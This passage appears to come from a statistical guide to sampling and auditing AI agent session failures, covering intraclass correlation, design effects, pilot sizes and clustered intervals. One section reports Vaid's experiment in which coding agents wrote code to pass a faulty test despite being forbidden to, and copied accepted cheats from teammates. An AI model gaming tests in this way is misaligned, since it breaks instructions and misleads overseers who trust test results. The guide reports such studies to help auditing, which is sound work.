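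Suppose 10% of sessions fail, the correlation between sessions by the same user is 0.10, and the correlation between sessions by colleagues is 0.03. After one failed session, another session by the same user has a 19% chance of failing, one by a colleague has a 12.7% chance, and one from another organization still has a 10% chance. A mixed model with a random effect for each organization and each user estimates the variance between organizations, between users in the same organization, and between sessions by the same user. For a 0/1 outcome, a linear model is the simplest choice because its variances are on the same scale as the failure rate.

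### Why failures resemble one another

Users bring similar work each time and keep their habits, so someone who writes vague requests will probably write the next one vaguely too. Users also react to the agent's responses. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model in which each response affects the user's next prompt, which then affects the next response. This makes turns depend on one another, and if the feedback is strong enough, averaging over a longer conversation can make an estimate less precise.

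The work itself may affect how alike failures are more than the choice of model does. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a report on a system for sorting and searching agent logs, compared four models that each judged whether 2,737 automated security warnings were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, although only about 120 would be expected if their errors were independent. A single code repository accounted for 46% of those 574, and Dar suspects that some of its answer labels are wrong. Without that repository, all four were wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected. One user's sessions can therefore seem to fail together because of a faulty grading rule or because the codebase is hard.

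Within an organization, users often share instructions, tools, permissions and credentials. Dar describes a group of nearly identical authentication errors involving the same external service. A revoked API token (a secret string that a program uses to prove it may access a service) had caused failures across many otherwise unrelated runs. Someone reading these runs one at a time might have taken them for separate problems. Dar calls the case anecdotal and gives no counts, so we can't use it to estimate the ICC.

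Another shared fault in *Taxi* was a search tool that returned no matches for valid searches. The agents often found another way to finish the task. A fault like this can make step failures strongly correlated while leaving session failures almost independent. A fault on the vendor's side could affect every customer on the same day. The failures would then cluster by date, and an ICC calculated by organization would not show the pattern.

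Shared instructions can also have a large effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five parts of an agent's setup on scientific tasks. In their main experiments, the information supplied with the task affected the score more than the underlying model or the time allowed. If one company gives its agents a full guide to its systems and another gives them nothing, the difference is likely to affect all the users in each company.

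#### Agents that copy one another

Agents that work together can also pass failures to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

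Those two rates imply a very high ICC. If one team in 20 had an accepted cheat in its record, about 8.5% of all agents would cheat, and the ICC by team would be about 0.5. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

The setting was artificial. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. But the experiments show that cheating can carry over from one piece of work to the next, and that it did so more within a conversation than through notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were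 39% and 32%. An auditor should therefore record which agents share a conversation, a memory file or a log of past work, and treat each group that shares one as a single cluster, even if its members belong to different users.

### What field data suggest

We found no ICC for agent failures by user or by organization. The closest evidence on failures comes from Tang and colleagues, who grouped coding sessions by repository. When a developer corrected the agent at least once in a session, the chance of a correction in the next session in the same repository was 0.519, compared with 0.336 when the session had no corrections.

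The difference, about 0.18, is the correlation between adjacent sessions if earlier and later sessions have the same overall rate. That rate would be 0.336 / (1 − 0.183), or 41%.

An ICC covers every pair of sessions in a cluster, including pairs months apart, but Tang and colleagues' figures cover only adjacent sessions. If repositories differ in lasting ways, distant sessions will be as alike as adjacent ones, and the ICC will also be about 0.18. If trouble only carries over from one session to the next, the correlation will fall to 0.03 for sessions two apart and less than 0.01 for sessions three apart. In a repository with 12 sessions, roughly the average number, the correlation over all pairs would then be only 0.04. Busy repositories also contribute most of the adjacent pairs, and those with one session contribute none.

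A repository is neither a user nor an organization. Some of the similarity may also come from session length, because a developer who always works in long sessions gives the agent more chances to need correcting. Tang and colleagues have published data on every session, so anyone could calculate the full ICC by repository.

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, did estimate full ICCs by repository, but for pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can accept or reject. For agents' pull requests, the ICC was 0.39 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.52) for time to resolution and 0.26 for rejection. In a comparison of agent and human pull requests in the same repositories, the ICC for rejection was 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for people, so agents' results seem to depend more on the repository than people's do.

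The rejection figures are ICCs on a latent scale. They assume a continuous tendency toward rejection behind each yes-or-no outcome, and measure the share of variation in that tendency that lies between repositories. An auditor averaging zeros and ones needs the ordinary ICC, calculated from the zeros and ones themselves, which is smaller. If repositories follow a bell curve on the latent scale, a latent ICC of 0.26 corresponds to an ordinary ICC of about 0.19 when half of all pull requests are rejected and about 0.11 when a tenth are. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found a similar gap in British medical records, where latent ICCs for clinical events were much larger than ordinary ones.

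Russo's ICC of 0.26 also leaves out differences between repositories that the size of the change, the choice of agent and other recorded factors could explain. An auditor who reports a plain failure rate hasn't adjusted for those factors and so needs the unadjusted ICC, which would be higher. But a rejected pull request isn't always a failure, since a maintainer may turn down good code for other reasons.

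Some evidence about individual users comes from chatbots. *RAW* (2026) examined whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request, based partly on public logs that identify users by a scrambled internet address. Accounting for how alike each user's conversations were multiplied the standard errors by about 1.2 to 6.55 across all nine groups of these logs. These multiples can't be turned into an ICC for an audit, because they depend on how many conversations each user had as well as on how alike they were, and because they concern the effect of a refusal rather than a failure rate.

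### Why benchmark values don't carry over

Researchers have published many ICCs for agents on benchmarks, and most are far higher. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question. Their ICCs ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents.

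In these figures, each cluster is a question and each unit within it is one attempt at that question. Every attempt has the same wording and right answer, so attempts differ only through the randomness of the model and its tools. But a user rarely brings the same task twice, so most of the variation in difficulty that separates benchmark questions occurs within a single user's work, where it lowers the ICC.

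Suppose the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.6, and a tenth of the variance in task difficulty lies between users. The outcomes of two different tasks from the same user would have a correlation of 0.06. Nobody knows how much of the variance actually lies between users for any deployed agent. Benchmarks give every attempt the same working environment, so they can't be used to measure the effect of one company's expired access token.

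A high ICC is a problem for an auditor who samples users, because each extra session from the same user adds less information. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ICC as desirable because, in their work, it means that an agent's results on a question are repeatable.

Their estimates also fall as the number of trials rises, in one case from 0.648 with two trials per question to 0.561 with 64. Their printed formula for the variance between questions doesn't subtract the part due to chance, which is large when there are few trials. That omission alone would give an estimate of about 0.64 with two trials, so it probably explains nearly all of the fall. The estimator worked through above subtracts that part.

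Wiedmann and colleagues grouped runs by agent configuration instead, with five runs of each. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt, and 39.4% among all completed runs. These percentages are ICCs, but for a continuous score rather than for failure or success. They also chose configurations that differed widely, from giving the agent no information about the task to giving it a full recipe. The customers of one product may be much more alike, or they may differ in ways the experiment didn't cover.

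### How the value can mislead

The ICC for a common failure is a poor estimate of the ICC for a rare one. Gulliford and colleagues concluded in *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data* (2005) that researchers can use an outcome's prevalence to help choose which ICC to assume. The ICCs converted from Russo's latent scale also vary with prevalence. The same spread between repositories gives an ICC of 0.19 at a 50% rejection rate, 0.11 at 10% and only 0.03 at 2%.

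Chatfield and Farewell (2019) suggest that a plausible ICC is no higher than the smallest of the overall rate, one minus that rate, and a third. For a failure that affects 5% of sessions, the limit would be 0.05. This limit holds if users' true rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, and don't pile up at 0% or 100%. Agent failure rates may well pile up there. For example, if a broken login makes every session fail for 2% of users, and no other user's sessions ever fail, the ICC is 1.

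ICCs in medical data can also exceed the suggested limit, and they vary a lot by type of failure. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* lists ICCs for complications among women treated at the same center.

| Complication | How common | ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine rupture | 0.3% | 0.005 | below 0.001 to 0.011 |
| Placental abruption | 5.7% | 0.016 | 0.003 to 0.029 |
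| Postpartum hemorrhage | 12.5% | 0.248 | 0.110 to 0.387 |
| Severe hypertension | 18.3% | 0.334 | 0.169 to 0.499 |
| Any complication due to hypertension | 70.2% | 0.183 | 0.072 to 0.294 |

Rare complications have low ICCs, but prevalence doesn't explain all the differences between ICCs. Severe hypertension has a higher ICC than the much broader group of complications that includes it, though the intervals overlap.

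In coding sessions too, some types of failure recur more than others. Tang and colleagues looked at adjacent sessions in a repository where both had trouble. If the first had an operational error, such as a wrong path or a malformed command, the second was 4.1 times as likely as usual to have the same kind of error. For faulty code, the ratio was only 1.6. A wrong path will probably keep causing errors until somebody corrects it, while a bug in one feature may have little connection to bugs in the next. An ICC for all failures combined could therefore be much too low for failures caused by the setup.

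One unusual cluster can dominate an estimate even in a large study. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* used data from 1,047 Australian doctors. The ICC for treating blood-related problems was 0.027, but excluding one doctor lowered it to 0.011, because these problems were treated at more than half of that doctor's visits. The published interval of 0.024 to 0.030 did not reflect this sensitivity. Excluding one of Russo's 392 repositories would likewise lower the ICC for resolution time from 0.39 to 0.31.

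Estimates of how alike failures are within a user are very unreliable when they come from only a few users. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analysed 202 conversations from four people and reported that 47.8% of the statistical findings it checked did not hold up after allowing for dependence. Leaving out one person at a time gave shares from 43.3% to 67.5%.

Labelling errors change the ICC too. Suppose an automated judge catches 80% of failed sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and its errors are unrelated to the user. If 10% of sessions fail and the true ICC is 0.10, the judge's labels will have an ICC of about 0.05, because random mistakes add variance within users. If the judge's errors cluster by user, they will make each user's sessions look more alike than they are.

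### Running a pilot

A pilot for estimating the ICC should include several dozen users with several sessions each. The standard error of the estimate is approximately:

(1 − ICC) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC) × √(2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)(*m* − 1)))

Here *m* is the number of users and *n* is the number of sessions from each user. The table applies this to a true ICC of 0.10.

| Pilot | Sessions to read | Standard error of the ICC |
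|---|---|---|
| 20 users, 5 sessions each | 100 | 0.09 |
| 100 users, 4 sessions each | 400 | 0.05 |
| 40 users, 10 sessions each | 400 | 0.04 |
| 10 users, 40 sessions each | 400 | 0.05 |

Reading 100 sessions barely distinguishes an ICC of 0.10 from zero or from 0.25. Even the best 400-session pilot leaves a range of about 0.02 to 0.18. The formula assumes normally distributed data, so it probably understates the uncertainty for rare failures, and the plan with only ten users is less reliable than its standard error suggests. A reasonable target is forty users with ten sessions each, or all available sessions for users who have fewer than ten. Users with only one session provide no information about how alike failures are within a user.

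The auditor should draw each user's sessions at random from the whole period, because consecutive sessions may be more alike than the rest. Whoever reads the sessions should note the apparent cause and date of every failure, which makes shared faults easier to spot. To get an interval for the ICC, Russo resampled whole repositories at random, recalculated the ICC each time and took the middle 95% of the results. In an audit by user, the auditor can do the same with users instead of repositories. Recalculating the ICC with each user left out in turn will show whether the result depends on one person.

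The correlation between colleagues is harder to estimate because most services have far fewer organizations than users. If the true value is 0.03 and the auditor reads 20 sessions from different users in each of 20 organizations, the standard error is about 0.025, almost as large as the value being estimated. An automated judge can label many more sessions, which reduces chance variation, but its mistakes will still distort the ICC.

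### What to assume without a pilot

The largest collection of comparable values comes from primary care. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research* (2004) reports a median ICC of 0.010 across 1,039 variables, with the middle half between 0 and 0.032. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* found a similar median of 0.016 and a 95th percentile of 0.099. Failures within one agent user are probably more alike than patients within one practice, since the same person chooses all the tasks. The coding data also suggest higher values, though an ICC of 0.2 on the 0/1 scale would be large.

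The ranges below are judgments based on these figures, not measurements. The column for colleagues is especially uncertain because it rests almost entirely on the expectation that different colleagues' sessions have less in common than one person's sessions do.

| Share of sessions that fail | ICC, same user | ICC, different users in one organization |
|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.02 |
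| About 10% | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| About 40% | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.10 |

For a failure rate near 10%, sensible starting values for the ICC are 0.10 for sessions from the same user and 0.03 for sessions from colleagues. It is better to plan with a value that is somewhat too high, which only adds some reading, than with one that is too low, which leaves an interval too wide to use. These values don't apply to failures with a single shared cause, such as a revoked token or a missing permission, which can have an ICC close to 1 within the affected organization's users and systems. An auditor who finds such a failure should count the affected sessions in the overall rate and also report it as an incident, with the number of sessions it touched.

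## How many organizations, users and sessions to read

The design effect measures how much precision an audit loses when one user's sessions tend to fail together. It is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same number of sessions. Given a value for the ICC, the auditor can calculate the design effect before reading any sessions and use it to work out how many users are needed for a target margin of error.

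### From correlation to design effect

Suppose the auditor reads *m* sessions from each of many users. Each session's outcome has variance σ², and any two sessions from the same user have correlation ρ, the ICC. A user's number of failures is a sum of *m* outcomes, so its variance contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

variance of a user's failures = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the user's failure rate:

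variance of a user's failure rate = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With independent sessions it would be σ²/*m*, so the part in square brackets is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Adding users shrinks the variance for clustered sessions and the variance for independent sessions by the same factor, so their ratio, the design effect, stays the same. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, credits the design effect formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. With ten sessions per user and an ICC of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.10 = 1.9. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 400 sessions give about as much information as 211 independent ones. The confidence interval is √1.9 times as wide as it would be with 400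 independent sessions, or about 38% wider.

However many of one user's sessions the auditor reads, they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent sessions, which is ten at an ICC of 0.10. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number *n* needed from a single cluster to match *n*₀ independent observations:

*n* = *n*₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − *n*₀ρ)

At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.10, nine sessions from one user give as much information as five independent sessions, and 81 give as much as nine. However many sessions are read from that user, they give less information than ten independent sessions.

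The same limit applies to an automated judge that rates one session repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item in the VerifyBench benchmark, using various models and prompts. The ICCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repeated ratings of the same session are therefore a poor substitute for reading more sessions.

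Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, or about 12.6 per repository. The correlation between adjacent sessions was about 0.18. These figures give a design effect of roughly 3.1, so the sample estimates the share of sessions with trouble about as precisely as 6,600 independent sessions would.

This calculation makes three assumptions that are not quite true: every repository has the same number of sessions, distant sessions are as alike as adjacent ones, and the repositories are a random sample of independent clusters. Tang and colleagues combined one source averaging about ten sessions per repository with another averaging 29. Allowing for that difference alone raises the design effect to about 3.7 and lowers the effective sample size to 5,600. But if trouble carries over only from one session to the next, the average correlation could be as low as 0.04,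 and the effective sample size would be about 14,000. The design effect also doesn't correct for any bias from including only developers who chose to make their logs public.

Other measurements of coding agents give a similar range. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found repository-level ICCs of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 for three measures of agents' behavior, which it calls divergence, omission and repair. With ten sessions per repository, the design effects would be about 2.4, 1.7 and 2.4. These measures are not failure rates, but they suggest a planning value of 0.10 is reasonable.

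### Adding organizations

When users belong to organizations, a session has two kinds of related session in the sample. With *m* sessions from each user and *k* users from each organization, *m* − 1 other sessions come from the same user and *m*(*k* − 1) come from colleagues. Each kind has its own correlation:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ_user + *m*(*k* − 1)ρ_org

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives this three-level formula for pupils in classrooms in schools. The table applies it to four ways of reading 2,000 sessions, with correlations of 0.10 between sessions from the same user and 0.03 between sessions from colleagues.

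| Organizations | Users in each | Sessions per user | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 435 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 4.0 | 504 |
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 1.9 | 1,053 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 1.3 | 1,575 |

The correlation between colleagues' sessions is less than a third of the correlation between sessions from the same user, but it reduces the effective sample size more in the first row because each session has 90 related sessions from colleagues and only nine from its own user. Reading one session from each of 2,000 users barely helps if they all work for the same 20 organizations. Even an unlimited number of sessions from those organizations would be equivalent to at most about 667 independent sessions (20/0.03).

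That limit applies only if the 20 organizations are a sample from a larger group. Anglin puts a similar question to people who test text classifiers: are the available texts a sample of those the classifier will face, or all of them? If the service has exactly 20 customers and the audit describes this month's log, an audit that covers all 20 can't miss an unusual customer. Differences between organizations then add no sampling error, and with equal numbers of sessions in each, the design effect becomes:

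design effect = 1 − ρ_org + (*m* − 1)(ρ_user − ρ_org)

For the first row of the table this is 1.6, so the 2,000 sessions give as much information as 1,250 independent sessions. An auditor who wants to predict how the agent will perform for the next 20 customers has to use the earlier figure of 435 instead.

### When some users have far more sessions

The calculations so far assume that every user supplies the same number of sessions. An auditor who reads every session from each sampled user will read many more from some users than from others. Anglin considers the average cluster size a reasonable stand-in for *m*, but Rutterford and colleagues warn that using it underestimates the design effect when cluster sizes vary a lot. They recommend an adjustment once the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean) exceeds 0.23. In the invented deployment,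 where 900 light users run two sessions each and 100 heavy users run 82 each, the coefficient is 2.4.

The adjustment for unequal cluster sizes replaces the average cluster size with (CV² + 1) times the average, where CV is the coefficient of variation of cluster size. This is the size-weighted average, or the average number of sessions run by the user behind a randomly chosen session. In the invented deployment it is 67.6, compared with a plain average of ten. Weighting users by their sessions gives an ICC of 0.047, so the adjusted design effect is 1 + 66.6 × 0.047, or 4.1, compared with 1.4 using the plain average.

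Neither is right, but the design effect can be calculated directly from the difference between each user's number of failures and the number expected at the pooled rate of 7.7%. The expected square of this difference is 0.38 for a light user and 8.8 for a heavy one, which averages 1.22 over all users. The pooled rate from 40 random users therefore has a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for 400 random sessions. The design effect is the ratio of the variances, 1.7.

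The adjusted formula fails here because failure rates depend on how much people use the agent. A heavy user's 82 sessions form 3,321 pairs, while a light user's two sessions form one, so almost all pairs of sessions from the same user belong to heavy users. Heavy users' sessions fail 5% of the time, which is close to the pooled rate. Light users' sessions fail 20% of the time, which raises the ICC to 0.047 even though light users contribute hardly any pairs. Averaging the correlation over pairs instead of sessions gives 0.011, and the formula then gives the correct 1.7.

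The formula can also underestimate the design effect. Suppose that all light users have a 5% failure rate, half of the heavy users have a 0% failure rate, and the other half have a 10% failure rate. The session-weighted ICC would be 0.043 and the formula would give a design effect of 3.9, but the true value would be 4.5.

Unequal weights cause a similar problem. A common shortcut estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the design with 200 random users and two sessions from each, 360 sessions have a weight of 5 and 40 have a weight of 205. The shortcut gives an effective sample size of 59 for these 400 sessions. Direct calculation gives about 85, which is higher because the heavily weighted sessions come from users whose outcomes vary less. When use is very uneven, it's safer to calculate the variance from a pilot,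 or from a simulated log with plausible failure rates, than to rely on a single ICC.

### How many sessions to read from each user

Reading one session per user gives the most information per session, but it's rarely the best use of a reader's time. Suppose that learning a user's project costs *C* and reading one session costs *c*. With *u* users, the total cost is *u*(*C* + *mc*) and the variance is σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / (*um*). Multiplying the two removes *u* and leaves σ² times this expression:

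(*C* + *mc*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*]

The best *m* makes this product as small as possible. Two of its terms depend on *m*: *mc*ρ, which grows with *m*, and *C*(1 − ρ)/*m*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

best *m* = √[(*C*/*c*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If learning a project takes 40 minutes and reading a session takes 10, the time ratio is 4. At an ICC of 0.10, the best number of sessions to read per user is √(4 × 9), or 6. It would be about 11 at an ICC of 0.03 and 4 at 0.20.

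An auditor doesn't need to use exactly the best number. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each subject costs 60 units and each measurement costs ten. The formula for the best number of measurements per subject gives 3.74. The total cost is 8,400 units with four measurements per subject and 8,640 with three, but 12,180 with one.

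When the ICC is very low and reaching a new cluster is expensive, a few large clusters can be much cheaper than many small ones. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* compares designs for pass-or-fail quality checks. At an ICC of 0.01, two clusters of 13 samples and 20 clusters of one sample both kept the chance of each kind of wrong verdict below 10%. The two-cluster design cost $1,260 and the 20-cluster design $10,200, at prices that work out to $500 per cluster and $10 per sample. But an auditor who visits only two organizations can't check whether the ICC is that low.

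The same method gives the number of users per organization. If arranging access to an organization takes four hours and a user with six sessions takes 100 minutes, the correlations of 0.10 and 0.03 give about four users per organization.

### From a target margin to a number of users

Suppose an auditor expects about 10% of sessions to fail and wants a 95% interval of plus or minus three percentage points.

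1. Find the number of independent sessions needed: 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03², or about 384.
2. Choose the number of sessions per user. With the reading times above, this is six.
3. Calculate the design effect: 1 + 5 × 0.10, or 1.5.
4. Multiply the sessions by the design effect, which gives 576.
5. Divide by the sessions per user and round up. This gives 97 users and 582 sessions.

The table shows what other numbers of sessions per user would cost for the same precision.

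| Sessions per user | Users | Sessions | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 321 |
| 3 | 154 | 462 | 180 |
| 6 | 97 | 582 | 162 |
| 10 | 73 | 730 | 170 |
| 20 | 56 | 1,120 | 224 |
| 40 | 48 | 1,920 | 352 |

Anything from three to ten sessions per user is fine. Past that, the auditor reads hundreds of extra sessions to save a few users.

Rutterford and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over a range of ICCs, because published estimates are often very uncertain. At six sessions per user, the auditor would need 74 users if the ICC were 0.03 and 113 if it were 0.15. If nobody has a good estimate, the auditor can use the first 40 users as the pilot and set the final number of users afterwards.

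The plan assumes that every sampled user has at least six sessions, but the invented deployment's light users have fewer. To estimate the pooled rate without weights, the auditor also has to draw users in proportion to their number of sessions.

An auditor who first has to sample organizations must read more sessions. With four users per organization and six sessions per user, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.10 + 18 × 0.03, or 2.04, so the auditor needs 33 organizations. With so few clusters, the multiplier of 1.96 is slightly too small, and Rutterford and colleagues recommend using the t-distribution instead. This increases the sample to 36 organizations, 144 users and 864 sessions, or about 384 hours of work including access. If the service has only 20 organizations and the audit covers them all, 85 users spread evenly across them are enough to describe the current log.

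The simple formula in the first step also underestimates the sample needed for rarer failures. For a 5% failure rate and a margin of five percentage points, it gives 73 independent sessions. Anglin's table, which uses an interval that is more reliable near 0% and 100%, gives 93.

An ever-failed rate needs a separate plan because each user supplies only one yes-or-no outcome. To estimate a rate near 42% to within five points, an auditor needs about 375 users from a large service and has to read all their sessions from the period. At ten sessions per user, that is up to 3,750 sessions, though the auditor can stop reading a user's sessions at the first failure.

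### What a sample with no failures can show

If a failure is so rare that the sample may contain none, the auditor needs an upper bound on its rate. If a share *p* of sessions fail, *n* independent sessions contain no failures with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives *p* as about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. An auditor who finds no failures in 3,000 independent sessions can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

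With a design effect of 3, the 3,000 sessions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that using the effective sample size this way is only a first approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

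The two methods give the same variance. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* gives the variance of a beta-binomial count, which contains the same factor, 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, for a cluster of *n* observations. But the two methods can give quite different bounds. Suppose 3,000 sessions without a failure came from 150 users with 20 sessions each, and the ICC is 0.10.

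| Method | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Treat all 3,000 sessions as independent | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.18% |
| Divide by the design effect of 2.9 | 0.29% |

Dividing by the design effect is too cautious here, but the beta-binomial result depends on the shape of the distribution. If failures were confined to a few users who each fail about 10% of the time, the ICC would be nearly the same, but the bound would be about 0.23%.

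An auditor can't tell how failures cluster from a sample with no failures, so the ICC has to come from another source. If a user's sessions either all fail or all succeed, as they might with a broken login, the 3,000 sessions from 150 users count as only 150 observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 2%. An auditor worried about such failures should read one session from each of as many users as possible.

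Kaur also advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends reporting that interval for the actual counts, alongside a bound from a model that accounts for clustering.

Failures and trials have to be counted in the same unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and found four on which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those responses were harmful.

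If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts could have had four to 20 bad responses in total, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate that rate from the published count. Auditors of agents make the same mistake if they report how many users had a failure alongside how many sessions they read.

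### Comparing two versions within the same users

Clustering can also help an auditor compare how often the old and new versions of an agent fail. If each user gets only one version, a few unusually demanding users in one group could make that version appear to fail more often. Having every user run some sessions on each version reduces this problem, because each user's demands then affect both versions alike and largely cancel out.

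Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, cover both cases with one formula for comparing two groups:

design effect = 1 + (*S* − 1)ρ

*S* measures how unevenly the two groups are spread across clusters. If every cluster has the same mix of the groups, *S* is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ, so clustering improves precision. If each cluster of size *m* belongs entirely to one group, *S* is about *m* and the usual design effect formula applies. In their example of ten medical centers with an ICC of 0.10, the design effect was 0.91 when the mix was similar in every center, 1.48 when it varied, and 4.28 when each center belonged entirely to one group.

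An audit might compare two versions of an agent using 100 users with ten sessions each, where the ICC is 0.10 and the failure rate is near 10%. If half the users get each version, the design effect is 1.9 and the difference in failure rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If each user runs five sessions on each version, the design effect is 0.9 and the standard error is 1.8 points. The first design would need about twice as many users to match the second design's standard error.

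Even the better design can detect only large improvements. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI edits to R code, calculates the smallest true effect that a test would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable effect = (*t*₀.₉₇₅ + *t*₀.₈₀) × *s*/√*n*

In the example, *n* is the number of users (100), *s* is the standard deviation of each user's difference between versions (0.18), and the two *t* values add up to about 2.83. The result is 5.1 percentage points, so the new version would have to halve the failure rate for the company to reliably detect the improvement.

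This calculation assumes that the new version changes every user's failure rate by about the same amount. If it helps some users and harms others, the differences themselves will cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of similarly ranked models on the same questions, grouped into 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median design effect for the differences was 1.88, but for two pairs it was 31.5 and 6.7, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects. An agent update that improves work in one programming language and worsens it in another could raise the design effect in an audit in the same way.

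The company should also choose the version at random for each session. Comparing last month's sessions with this month's keeps the users the same, but their work may have changed. And if the old version leaves a broken file behind, auditors may blame the new version for the failure that follows.

One dataset can need a correction for clustering in some comparisons and not in others. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four AI models to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European cities. Each model answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers, and 25.8% of these named a particular person. Answers to the same prompt had an ICC of 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The published 95% interval for the overall rate, 24.1% to 27.6%, seems to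 treat all 2,400 as independent. With 407, it would run from about 22% to 30%.

The correction also matters for comparing languages, since each prompt was in only one language. On nine matched pairs of prompts, the models named a person in 36.7% of answers in English and 15.6% in the local language. The p-value was 0.000007 when the answers were treated as independent but 0.074 after the correction, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

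The same correction would be a mistake when comparing models. Every model answered every prompt, so a prompt that tends to produce names raises all four rates. Żatuchin therefore compared the models within each prompt. Perplexity Sonar Pro named someone in 34.0% of answers and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21.8%, a difference of 5.79 standard errors. Ignoring the prompts would have given about 4.7 standard errors. Dividing the sample size by 5.90 would have given about 1.9, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

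## Computing the interval and reporting the result

Once every sampled session has a label, the auditor can calculate a failure rate and an interval around it. Suppose the auditor of the invented deployment draws 100 of the 1,000 users at random and reads every session those users ran that month. The table shows a typical result.

| Users drawn | Number | Sessions each | Failed sessions in total |
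|---|---|---|---|
| Light, no failures | 57 | 2 | 0 |
| Light, one failure | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| Light, two failures | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Heavy, with 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8 failures | 10 | 82 | 41 |
| Everyone | 100 | | 77 of 1,000 |

The pooled rate is 7.7%. The usual formula for a proportion, √(0.077 × 0.923 / 1,000), gives a standard error of 0.84 percentage points, but it assumes 1,000 separate random draws. The auditor made only 100 draws, one for each user, so the standard error must be calculated from the users' totals.

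### The clustered standard error

1. Multiply each user's number of sessions by the pooled rate. This gives the failures to expect from that user: 0.154 for a light user and 6.314 for a heavy one.
2. Subtract the expected failures from the actual ones. The difference is 0.846 for a light user with one failure and −2.314 for a heavy user with four.
3. Square the 100 differences and add them up, which gives 119.
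4. Multiply by the number of users divided by the number of users minus one. Here that is 119 × 100/99, or about 120.
5. Take the square root and divide by the number of sessions. The result is 10.96/1,000, or 1.1 percentage points.

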